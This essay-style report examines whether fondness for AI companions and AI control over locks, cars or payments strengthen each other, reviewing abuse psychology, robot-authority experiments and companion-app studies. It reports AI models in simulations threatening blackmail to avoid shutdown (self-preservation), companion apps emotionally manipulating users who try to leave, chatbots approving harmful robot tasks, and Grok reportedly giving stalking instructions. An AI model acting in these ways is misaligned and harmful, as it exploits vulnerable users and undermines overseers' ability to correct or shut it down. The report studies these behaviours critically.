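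These two cases show that a company can cut off a paying customer by mistake, over something unrelated to the service he loses, and take days to correct it. Two news stories aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, and it may well be rare.

### Spare keys, competition and the law

Even if all of this is true, a provider's leverage over someone like Maria may stay small. She can keep a spare key under a flowerpot. If her provider treats her badly, a competitor will want her business, and if it cheats her, she can complain to a regulator.

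For most of the products on sale in late 2026, this is largely right. Jackson's week without Alexa was merely an irritation because he had another way to do everything Alexa did. But a spare key protects against only one of the two problems. It lets Maria in on the night of a suspension but does nothing about the 12 payments that make her reluctant to leave the service. A lock that works with several assistants would make leaving easier for her.

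Chatbot makers have to compete for their users every day, since an unhappy user can open another app within a minute. A maker of locks or cars competes hardest before the sale. Afterwards, a rival has to offer enough to cover the cost of replacing the equipment. Some rivals will cover the cost of switching, as Google is doing with its free import tools, but importing someone's chatbot memories costs less than buying them a new lock, and far less than buying them a new car.

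So far the law has done most for borrowers, though its protection has been uneven. By the time of the judgment against USASF, thousands of people had been unable to start their cars and the company no longer existed. American enforcement has since weakened. The CFPB withdrew from a case against another auto finance company in April 2025 and the next month ended an order against a third ahead of schedule, as Covington and colleagues record. A proposed change would also exempt most independent and midsize auto lenders from the CFPB's routine examinations, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). India's rules are much stricter, with their one-hour deadline and hourly compensation, but they apply to lenders collecting a debt, and Jackson and Buttfield-Addison owed nothing.

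## Whether attachment and control strengthen each other

The premise that attachment and control strengthen each other is about people who are fond of an AI that also controls something they need. It doesn't describe Fenix's borrowers, who needed their lights but had no particular reason to be fond of the company, or the users who mourned Soulmate, a chatbot that controlled nothing they needed. The premise could be true because fondness makes control harder to escape, because control deepens fondness, or both.

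The nearest human example is a woman who loves a man who abuses her and controls her money. Most of the support for the idea that attachment and control strengthen each other comes from decades of psychological research on why some women in that position stay. Experiments on robots with authority over people give more reason to doubt this idea.

### How mistreatment can deepen a bond

In 1981 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed a theory of traumatic bonding. It holds that a strong attachment can form when one partner has much more power than the other and alternates between treating them badly and well. In *He Loves Me; He Loves Me Not* (1994), a thesis on women who had left abusive partners, Henderson explains how each of these conditions is supposed to contribute to the attachment.

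The unequal power gradually lowers the weaker partner's opinion of herself. She comes to believe that she cannot manage without him, and as she does less for herself, the belief starts to come true. He comes to overestimate his own power, which makes the relationship even more unequal.

Alternating abuse and kindness strengthens attachment through relief. After a violent episode, many abusers apologise, promise to change and declare their love, so the person who frightened and hurt the woman is also the one who comforts her. Learning experiments suggest why the bond can be so hard to break. Once rewards stop, an animal that was rewarded only now and then for an action keeps trying for longer than one that was rewarded every time. In a 1955 experiment, dogs that people sometimes indulged and sometimes punished became more oriented towards humans than dogs that people always indulged. Dutton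 and Painter compare the woman's bond to an elastic band, which stretches as she spends time away from her abuser and then pulls her back as her fear fades and she thinks more about the good times.

Only part of the theory applies to Maria's front door. A lock that opens every time gives its provider power over her, but the provider doesn't alternate between treating her badly and treating her well. The closest equivalent would be a door that sometimes stayed locked until an assistant apologised warmly and let her in. So even if the theory is right, it gives no reason to expect a dependable lock to make anyone fonder of the AI that operates it.

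### Seventy-five women who had left

In *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, Dutton and Painter (1993) tested their theory with 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. They interviewed the women, gave them questionnaires, and questioned them again six months later.

To measure how sharply a partner's behavior swung, they asked each woman to recall the first, worst and last abusive incidents and rate how he had treated her before, during and after each one, from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). The score was the average gap between his treatment of her during an incident and after it. A man rated −5 during his attacks and +4 afterwards would score 9, while one rated −5 and then −3 would score 2, though his attacks might have been just as bad. The questionnaire on continuing attachment asked women how far they agreed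 with statements such as "I spend a lot of time still thinking about him".

*Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* reports that women's attachment to their abusive former partners had fallen by only about 27% after six months. The amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power between the partners together accounted for 55% of the variation in the attachment that remained. Intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors.

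That is a close fit for psychology, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A formula fitted to only 75 women will tend to match them better than it would match other people. A woman who still longs for her partner may also remember him as kinder after each incident than he was, in which case her attachment would have raised his intermittency score, rather than the intermittency causing her attachment. Everyone in the study had left, so the women with the strongest bonds may have been missing. The study also had no comparison group of women whose partners had power over them but treated them well, which would be the most useful group for understanding Maria's case.

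Henderson analysed data from 63 of the same 75 women and found no consistent link between abuse and emotional involvement after the separation. Women who had suffered more physical abuse were slightly more likely to expect a reunion (a correlation of 0.22). But those who had suffered more verbal and emotional abuse had less social contact with their former partners and felt more distant from them. Because the two analyses disagree about largely the same women, the result probably depends a good deal on which questions the researchers counted as measuring attachment. The encyclopedia entry *Traumatic Bonding* concludes that nobody has studied lasting affection for an abuser rigorously enough to settle the matter.

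Hostage-taking is a rough test of whether control creates attachment, because few people have more power over someone than a captor does. *The Invisible Abuser* (Lesiak and Gelsthorpe, 2025) cites an estimate based on FBI records of more than 1,200 hostage and barricade incidents. Only about 8% showed any sign of Stockholm syndrome, in which a hostage becomes attached to a captor. Extreme power alone therefore doesn't usually create a bond, although many hostages spend too little time with their captors for one to form.

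Lesiak and Gelsthorpe also interviewed 18 women in the UK who had loved abusive partners without depending on them for money. All had their own income, and many had lived apart from their partner. Most of the men had ended the relationship, and the women had badly wanted them back. One woman compared herself to a heroin addict who knows the drug will kill her. Three had moved to other cities to avoid running into their former partners.

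These women's experiences show that a powerful attachment to an abuser can form without financial control, but not whether financial control would have strengthened it, because the researchers recruited only women who said they had stayed solely for love. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe accept that captivity may intensify dependency even though a bond can form without it. The sceptic's example of people who grieve for chatbots also leaves open whether control would strengthen attachment.

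### Money and the decision to return

Some women return to an abusive partner because they love him or because they cannot afford to live anywhere else. *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship* (Rusbult and Martz, 1995) applied the investment model to intake interviews at a shelter for battered women. Women were more committed to their partners if they had poorer economic alternatives or had invested more in the relationship, for example by marrying. The more committed women were more likely to return to their partners immediately on leaving the shelter. *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships* (Rhatigan and Axsom, 2006) repeated the analysis with other women and found that satisfaction, alternatives and investments each contributed separately to commitment.

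Rusbult and Martz call this nonvoluntary dependence, and the term fits someone who stays mainly because she has nowhere better to go. Their results don't fit easily with traumatic bonding, because the women in the shelter were more committed when the abuse had been less severe, whereas Dutton and Painter found more attachment where there had been more abuse. Both findings could be right, since a woman may still long for a man she has decided never to live with again.

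The shelter study is good evidence that a lack of alternatives keeps people from leaving, but most of the evidence suggests that it does not also make them fonder. *Running on empty* describes three studies that developed a questionnaire for nonvoluntary dependence. Scores correlated with people's commitment, investments and alternatives, but not with their satisfaction. In a survey of abuse survivors by IWPR, an American research institute, 73% said that for economic reasons they had stayed with an abusive partner longer than they wanted to, or had gone back.

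Henderson's thesis includes a more direct comparison, though only as a side analysis. Six months after the women had left, she compared their incomes with how they felt about their former partners and what they had done.

| Six months after leaving | Correlation with income |
|---|---|
| Thought a reunion was likely | −0.20 |
| Had tried to get back together | −0.26 |
| Had social contact with him | −0.25 |
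| Still loved him and wanted to get back together | +0.25 |

Poorer women had tried harder to reunite but were less likely to say that they loved the man and wanted him back. If a lack of money deepened attachment, they should have been more likely to say so. Poverty seems instead to have pushed women towards men they did not especially want.

This evidence is too weak to rely on, however, because each correlation accounts for less than 7% of the variation, and Henderson ran 116 tests of her main hypotheses alone, so a few results of this size could easily be chance. Another of her findings suggests the opposite, since women who had considered returning because of money scored slightly higher on the attachment questionnaire (0.21). Financial need may increase attachment, or women who are worried about money may think more about the man who used to support them.

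Henderson concluded that psychological and economic factors played independent roles in how well women separated from their partners. Strube and Barbour (1984) similarly found, in a study of 251 abused women, that eight factors contributed independently to whether a woman left. Employment was one, and they also examined whether women gave love or economic hardship as a reason for living with the man. We would expect independent contributions if the effects of love and money simply add up, but these findings do not rule out an interaction. To test for one, a researcher would have to check whether love does more to keep a woman with her partner when she is also short of money.

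An experiment could give some women better alternatives and see whether their feelings changed. Henderson describes one that came close, in which Sullivan and Davidson assigned advocates to help women leaving a shelter find work, money, child care and social support, and compared them with women without this help. After ten weeks, so few of the women had gone back to their partners that the researchers could not find a difference in further abuse. They also could not separate the effect of the practical help from the effect of having a supportive person around.

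The evidence is better that fondness makes control harder to escape. Le and Agnew's pooled data left open whether happy partners come to see their alternatives as worse or whether people with poor alternatives talk themselves into being happy. Johnson and Rusbult (1989) cite an earlier study by Rusbult that followed dating relationships over time and found that people described their alternatives more negatively as they became more involved with a partner. We would expect the same pattern if Maria's affection for her AI made rival assistants look worse to her.

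A spare key, though, does not compete with the AI for Maria's affection, so she has no need to think less of it. Fondness for the AI might keep her from trying another assistant for years but not from leaving a key with a neighbour. In that case, it would strengthen lock-in but have little effect on how much she needs the AI when the door will not open.

### Where the comparison with abuse breaks down

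Traumatic bonding is supposed to work largely through fear, which an abused woman has reason to feel. Henderson draws on the psychiatrist John Bowlby's view that a threat drives people to seek closeness to whoever they are attached to, even if that person is the threat. Fear can also drive people away. In one study Henderson reviews, severe abuse and the fear of being killed predicted leaving better than a woman's resources did. A person whose smart lock fails is likely to be annoyed, or frightened if she is alone on a dark street, but she is not living with someone who may attack her.

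The violence matters too, because it creates the distress that the abuser then relieves. This alternation of bad and good treatment is supposed to bind a woman to her abuser, but a customer whose lock alternately failed and worked would more often conclude that it was badly made. Most people look for another product when one lets them down. When Amazon cut off Brandon Jackson's access to Alexa for a week, for example, he switched to Siri.

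Intent is harder to assess. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe argue that abusers deliberately create attachment to control their partners. The women they interviewed described men who won their trust by talking about painful childhoods like their own, and later used what they had learned to humiliate them. The researchers did not interview the men, so they had to infer the men's intent. A company that sells an assistant usually wants renewals and does not want to make Maria feel worthless. But it could still deliberately make the assistant colder when she is thinking of cancelling and warmer when she pays, which would fit the theory better than anything a faulty lock does.

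The economic half of this research is therefore a better guide to AI than the half about trauma. Poor alternatives and large investments keep people in jobs and with banks as well as in marriages, and no one has to be afraid for that to happen. (When a violent partner controls the smart devices in a home, fear, violence and intent are all present, but they come from the partner.)

### A robot that hands out money

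Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that a robot with authority was less persuasive than one without it. This is evidence against the idea that control makes people more receptive to a machine.

The researchers had 32 volunteers do attention and memory tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each person gave an answer, heard Pepper suggest another, and could then change their mind. The researchers measured how far the second answer moved from the first, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. They varied two kinds of authority. Pepper ran the experiment for some participants, while for others a human ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper. Pepper also controlled money, offering rewards for correct answers in one set of tasks and imposing penalties for wrong ones in another, as University of Toronto Engineering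 describes.

The robot Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge, and more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found its behavior domineering or a threat to their autonomy.

Psychologists call the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom of choice reactance. Someone about to take out the rubbish may leave it where it is if a flatmate orders them to do it, because obeying would feel like giving up the choice. The sceptic expects people to grow wary of an AI with visible power because of something like reactance.

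Saunderson and Nejat's results fit that account, and the aversion to a robot in authority seemed particularly strong among men. But the experiment was small and could not separate reactance from the other explanations. A human also introduced Pepper only in its helper role, so some participants may have trusted it more in that role because a person had vouched for it.

Pepper took money for wrong answers, not for disobedience, so participants lost no money by ignoring its advice if their own answer was right. Saunderson and Nejat draw on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, and suggest that participants saw the robot's suggestion as safer than their own estimate when rewards were at stake. A provider that could refuse to open Maria's door unless she agreed to a price rise would have the power to punish her for refusing, which Pepper lacked.

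### When people follow a robot in charge

Other experiments have found that authority makes a robot more influential. Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, report that robots in power can influence people's decisions more than humans do. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reports that when people work in a team with a human and a robot, whichever has authority influences them more. That paper also describes an experiment in which people were reluctant to comply with a robot's punishments and may not have accepted that it had the right to punish them.

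Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024), in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed this literature and distinguished power, authority and dominance, which researchers often confuse. They borrow a definition of power from social psychology, as unequal control over resources that people value. Authority is power that people accept. Dominance is only a controlling manner, and it often gives robots no influence. In one study, people who watched videos of a dominant robot trusted it less than a submissive one. Yet experiments modeled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies found that people consistently obeyed robots.

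A robot could therefore have power without authority, if people resented its control, or have authority while speaking gently. This distinction may explain some of the disagreement. *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction in three experiments with 431 people in total. Two of the experiments gave power to either a robot or a human and varied the justification. Some participants had reason to think the leader had earned the position through competence or a fair procedure, some had reason to think it had not, and some got no explanation. People complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate than with one whose power did not.

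The third experiment gave participants no such cue. They saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, and this accounted for their lower compliance with it. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not randomly assign people to see the robot as legitimate. Some other feature of the robot may have made it seem less legitimate and also made it easier to ignore.

The leaders in these experiments had the final say on decisions and controlled bonuses, according to the CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from that conference. This gave them a little control over something people want. But the participants were making uncertain choices on a website with a virtual robot, which had no control over whether they could get home. The third experiment also seems to conflict with Hou, Lee and Jung's finding that robots in power can outdo humans. Perhaps the robots in their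 experiments seemed to deserve their position, but the two sets of experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

### Persuasion, compliance and dependence

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Suppose Maria's AI recommends that she move her savings to a bank that pays the AI's provider a commission. If she comes to believe that the bank is better, the AI has persuaded her. If she doubts it but moves the money anyway to avoid trouble with the company that controls her door, she has complied. Both are different from being dependent on the AI.

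People can comply without being persuaded. *What If It Is Wrong*, by Karli, Cao and Huang, studies trust after a robot makes a mistake and illustrates its experiment with a person cooking under a robot supervisor. The person asks "What if it is wrong?" and checks the recipe, but then follows the robot and puts the wrong ingredient in the pot.

Saunderson and Nejat measured persuasion, which visible power seems to weaken. The Fenix study measured something closer to compliance. Fenix's lock made households warier of the loan, but it also made borrowers more likely to repay. Someone who dislikes being under a company's power may still do what the company wants if refusing means an evening without light. So even if the sceptic is right that control makes people more guarded, that doesn't show that it makes them less dependent. Wariness reduces dependence only if people act on it in time, as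 the households that turned down the loan did.

This distinction doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. Saunderson and Nejat's experiment and Hou, Lee and Jung's both examined influence over people's decisions, but their results pointed in different directions. None of these experiments measured dependence, since participants didn't need the robot after the experiment ended.

### Whether friendliness makes power acceptable

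A friendly relationship might make an AI's power seem legitimate, which would explain how attachment and control could strengthen each other without fear or mistreatment. This is a conjecture that no study appears to have tested directly. People accept some kinds of control more readily from those they like. Most of us would give a house key to a friend but not to an equally careful stranger. If an AI's warmth had the same effect, Maria might accept a refusal from her companion calmly but resent the same refusal from an unfamiliar system. Users would then show the least reactance toward a product that combined a relationship with control.

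Hou, Cheon and Jung describe one experiment that hints that a social tie can strengthen control. People usually followed a human's instruction over a robot's, but they followed the robot when they saw it as a member of their own group and the human had little authority. Group membership is a social tie, though not a friendship, and here it seems to have made people more likely to follow the robot's instructions. Juenke, Petri and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?*, also propose that people's sense of a social presence, together with legitimacy, helps explain when employees comply with an AI manager.

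Research from Georgia Tech points against the conjecture. Sidney Scott-Sharoni found that people preferred AI agents with a more human manner but were more likely to obey ones that sounded robotic. This was surprising because earlier research had suggested that people would be more influenced by an AI they liked. Perhaps people assume that an instruction in a machine-like voice comes from a rule or a calculation, but hear one in a chatty voice as an opinion. If they respond the same way to an AI that controls their front door, a warm manner would make them less likely to obey it.

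Cao and colleagues' experiments do not settle whether attachment and control strengthen each other, because they made power legitimate through competence and fairness and left out warmth. Maria may accept her lock's control simply because she chose the lock and it works. Warmth could even make a failure worse. Being locked out by an assistant that has asked about her sister every night might feel like a betrayal, whereas a keypad rejecting her code would be a nuisance.

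### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial seems to vary both whether an AI builds a relationship with people and whether it controls something they need. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) used a faintly similar design. The study of 335 people varied whether a robot made an appeal or gave a command, and whether it took the elevator first. But politeness in a queue is very different from a relationship, and the robot had little control over anything people needed, since they could take the next elevator.

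Researchers could fill the gap by lending people electric bicycles, since locking them out of their homes would be unethical. For a month, an AI would unlock the bicycle each morning for half the participants, while the other half would unlock it themselves and talk to the same AI about something else. Within each half, some would get a warm version of the AI and others a neutral version that talked just as much. This would reproduce the two-by-two comparison with a real but modest need.

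Halfway through, the researchers could offer everyone in the AI-controlled groups a free metal key to the bicycle in exchange for filling in a ten-minute form. If fondness makes control harder to escape, fewer people with the warm version should fill it in. To see whether control deepens fondness, the researchers could announce at the end that the AI was shutting down, give everyone a key so that nobody lost the use of the bicycle, and ask participants how sad they were to lose the AI.

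Such a trial would have to be large. With *n* people in each of the four groups, and scores with a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical chance error is

*σ/√n* for the average effect of warmth

*2σ/√n* for the interaction between warmth and control

The interaction compares two differences, each with its own error, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. Finding an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as finding an average effect of the same size.

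In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm manner raised separation distress by about 6 points out of 100. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. To have the same chance of detecting that control doubled the effect to 12 points, it would need about 2,200 people. If control raised the effect only to 9 points, it would need about 8,700, more than 270 times as many as Saunderson and Nejat had.

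## Who holds the leverage, and whether it matters if unused

Attachment and control give someone power over Maria only if that person or company can use her dependence and has a reason to, whether the two multiply or only add up. The obvious candidate is the company that runs her AI, but it could also be a partner who has the password to her account. The AI model itself might conceivably use its position for its own ends.

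### Companies that profit from a longer conversation

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave. Many people say goodbye before closing a chatbot, which gives the app a sign that they are about to leave. The paper found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions.

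The researchers tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to that farewell used emotional manipulation, with rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, never used it, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

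In about a third of the manipulative replies, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In 13%, it described physically holding the user back or behaved as if the user needed its permission to go.

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave immediately or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

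| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
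| Claim to exist solely for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. People did not seem to stay for pleasure. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of the users repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who told the clingy companion to take care of itself.

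These effects are large as ratios but small in absolute time. Even the hint kept people for only about 80 seconds more, which isn't a sign of dependence. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It therefore seems to work without a bond, although ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor proxy for Maria's years of evening conversations.

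The study does not show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways a possessive companion could arise. A company might train its model to maximize time in the app, or the model might learn to imitate jealousy from the fiction and online posts in its training data. Some users also choose a possessive companion, such as Character.AI's "possessive boyfriend" character. The paper does not test these hypotheses. But a company that learns about the behavior and leaves it in place benefits from it, whatever the cause.

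### From goodbyes to cars and wallets

A car could keep its doors locked, while a chatbot can only write about grabbing someone's arm. There is no evidence that a carmaker has used an assistant this way, and a robotaxi company would have a good reason not to, because a passenger who lingers delays the next paying customer. A company's method would depend on how it earns money. A carmaker that sells its assistant by subscription would gain little from prolonging the goodbye at the end of a journey, but it would gain from an emotional appeal when the driver tries to cancel. If cancelling also meant losing the remote door lock, the driver would have another reason to hesitate.

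An assistant that can spend money gives its provider a more direct incentive to influence purchases, because a shop or brand might pay for each sale. Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation* predicts that AI companions will use what they know about people to sell to them. In its example, an AI friend recommends hiking boots when the user is stressed and a favorite brand has a sale. The article is an opinion piece, but a large experiment supports part of its forecast.

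In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to receive after the experiment. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, and others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

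| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

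Talking with the chatbot made little difference unless it had been instructed to persuade, and labels did not significantly weaken the effect of that instruction. When offered a dollar in cash instead, people were about as willing to keep a book the chatbot had pushed as one they had found by searching. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade.

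The participants had little to lose, because the book was free and any novel might have suited them. They might have been more careful with a mortgage or a car. They also had no relationship with the chatbot and made the final choice themselves, so the experiment shows that a seller can influence purchases without attachment or control. It did not test how much more influence the seller would have over someone who trusts the assistant with secrets and lets it pay.

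Control of payments could matter most after a customer notices that the AI favors its sponsors. If the AI is only a shopping chatbot, she can use another one. In the invented example, Maria's switching costs would let her provider make its household service about $53 a month worse before leaving became worthwhile. The provider could take that amount by slightly overpricing her groceries, without ever threatening to use its control of her door lock.

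### Why a company might hold back

Companies also have reasons to restrain themselves. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who read the needy or threatening replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app or complain about it to others. A carmaker with an expensive brand has more to lose from such complaints than the maker of a free app.

However, reputation is a weak check on subtler methods. Hinting that the companion had one more thing to say was the most effective way to keep people talking, and it did not measurably increase their wish to quit, complain or sue. Most readers whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered did not notice it. A company that cared only about its reputation would learn to avoid melodrama and keep the techniques that customers don't notice.

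Courts could punish companies for things customers fail to notice, but American law covers some harms better than others. Knox and colleagues explain that tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, helps most when the harm is physical. It helps less when someone has lost only money, particularly if she accepted a user agreement, and least when the harm is purely emotional. Gamblers, for example, rarely win when they sue casinos for exploiting an addiction. On this account, a carmaker should worry much more about being sued over an assistant that causes a crash than over one that makes a lonely driver feel guilty for cancelling.

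State governments can also sue under consumer protection laws. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the company has since added safety measures and that a reporter who tested the service could not reproduce the behavior. Eight states are suing OpenAI over how ChatGPT earns people's trust and responds to vulnerable users, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The changes at Character.AI suggest that legal pressure can work, though the company could have made them for other reasons.

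Character.AI's later bankruptcy is weaker evidence, because the lawsuits may have had little to do with it. The company filed on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs.

The bankruptcy also shows that users cannot choose who will hold the power next. In December, Character.AI selected a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $24.7 million for the app, its models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is little more than a dollar per account. The sale still faced a court hearing and objections from state regulators.

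The assets for sale included users' private conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows whether the company had a right to use what went into them. He cites a notice from the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, which describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that their conversation would stay between the two of them. Maria may have good reason to trust the people who run her provider today, but a company that bought her account at auction would not have to show the same restraint unless a contract or law required it.

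### When someone else has the password

The person with the most power over a smart home may live in it. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines coercive control as abuse that continues over time and leaves a partner frightened and less free to run their own life. A single insult or look at someone's phone does not qualify. The sociologist Evan Stark, whose work shaped the idea, described the pattern as the "micro-regulation" of women's lives. England and Wales made coercive and controlling behavior between partners a crime in 2015.

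Connected devices let an abuser continue this regulation from another room or city. Sugiura, Button and colleagues (2024), in *The technification of domestic abuse*, analyzed 146 cases from press reports, 117 of them in the UK, and interviewed 21 professionals, including police officers and people who support victims. Abusers had changed the temperature of a victim's home through smart heating systems and used video doorbells to watch her come and go. Some kept access to a shared Alexa account after the relationship ended, and the account could reveal what she was doing and her new address.

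Cars combine several of these dangers. eSafety notes that a connected car's app may show where the car has been and send an alert when it enters or leaves an area. The app can also let someone remotely lock the doors, sound the horn, change the temperature, or start or stop the engine. A woman who has left her partner may not know that he still has a paired key or a profile on the family account.

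In a representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults that eSafety cites, 51% had experienced some form of technology-facilitated abuse. Of those, 37% said it had happened in a current or former intimate relationship, or about 19% of all adults. In another study, 42% of women who had experienced coercive control reported that their partner had abused or threatened them online or used technology to control or stalk them. These figures include abusive messages and phone tracking, so they don't measure how many people have been abused through a lock, a thermostat or a car.

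The UK cases have a similar limitation. Newspapers choose which crimes to report, and Sugiura and colleagues warn that their collection does not represent technological abuse in general. Many of the cases also involved threats and violence that overshadowed the use of devices. The review is good evidence that people use household technology this way, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often they do.

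In these cases, one person uses the AI to abuse another. A victim whose former partner listens through Alexa need not be fond of Alexa, and an ordinary thermostat with an app would be nearly as useful to that partner as an intelligent one. The attachment that helps create control is to a person. One professional told the researchers that victims are told that if they love their partner and have nothing to hide, they will hand over their passwords. Another described a client whose partner had persuaded her to accept a tracker on her phone so that he could come and save her if anything went wrong.

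A conversational assistant could still make such abuse worse. Suppose a partner had set up Maria's system and kept the main account. He could see when she opened the door, as with simpler smart locks, and might also be able to read what she had told the AI about him. A spare key would not stop him from reading it. The assistant's friendly manner would contribute to the harm because it had encouraged her to confide in something he controlled. Her provider might mean well and not know this was happening.

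AI can also help an abuser who lacks technical skills. According to eSafety, Grok reportedly gave step-by-step instructions when asked how to stalk a former partner, including which spyware to install. Sugiura and colleagues found that guidance on misusing devices was already available through an ordinary web search, so a chatbot may save an abuser time more than it gives him new abilities.

### What the model itself might do

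Every case so far involves a person or company that wants something. A model that operates a robot could harm someone by obeying a bad instruction, or it could use its position to get something for itself. These are different failures with different evidence, though people often discuss both as AI "turning against" its users.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether four chatbots available in December 2023 would accept harmful tasks for a robot. They told each chatbot to imagine that a language model controlled a robot that had arms and could see and speak, then had it rate whether the robot's tasks were acceptable. The tasks included 31 harmful ones, including theft, blackmail and secretly photographing people. HuggingChat, which ran on Meta's Llama 2, accepted 10 of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT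 accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3 and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1.

Taking away a person's mobility aid without permission was the only harmful task that none of the four chatbots rejected. The researchers quote a saying among wheelchair users that "breaking my wheelchair is like breaking my legs". A wheelchair user who depends on her chair to reach her kitchen would lose that freedom if a household robot moved it to the corner, even if the robot did not damage it. The chatbots may have read the request as tidying up, because it described moving an object and did not mention harm.

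All four chatbots rejected a task that the researchers labeled as sexual predation, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted one that described photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. A model may therefore reject a crime when it is named but approve the steps involved. This is a serious weakness in a system that controls a home, since an abusive partner is unlikely to describe his requests as abuse.

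The study cannot show how a robot in 2026 would behave. The researchers asked for written ratings, ran each test once and did not connect the chatbots to a robot. Today's models are far more capable and may reject many of these tasks. The team also judged a model unsafe if it approved even one harmful task. That strict standard is reasonable for a machine that can take away someone's wheelchair, but it gives little indication of how often such mistakes would occur.

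None of this suggests that the chatbots were trying to get anything from the wheelchair user. To use leverage for its own ends, a model would have to recognize that a person needed something and threaten to withhold it, for a purpose that nobody had given it. The closest evidence comes from simulations in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. Many of them threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and the leverage came from a secret rather than control of a door or a car. The simulations show that a model can work out how to use a person's vulnerability, but not that one has done this to a customer who depends on it at home.

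A companion AI's plea for its user not to leave is even weaker evidence. "I exist solely for you" sounds like self-interest, but a model can produce the sentence because needy characters say such things in fiction. Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people who feel protective towards an AI may refuse to switch it off even when they believe it is dangerous. This danger does not depend on the model wanting anything. If the same AI ran the household, its owner would also have a practical reason to keep it on.

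### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Maria could have a legitimate complaint even if her provider never raises its price unfairly, her partner never opens her account, and the model always does as she asks. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that being at the mercy of someone's unchecked power makes a person unfree, even if that power is never used.

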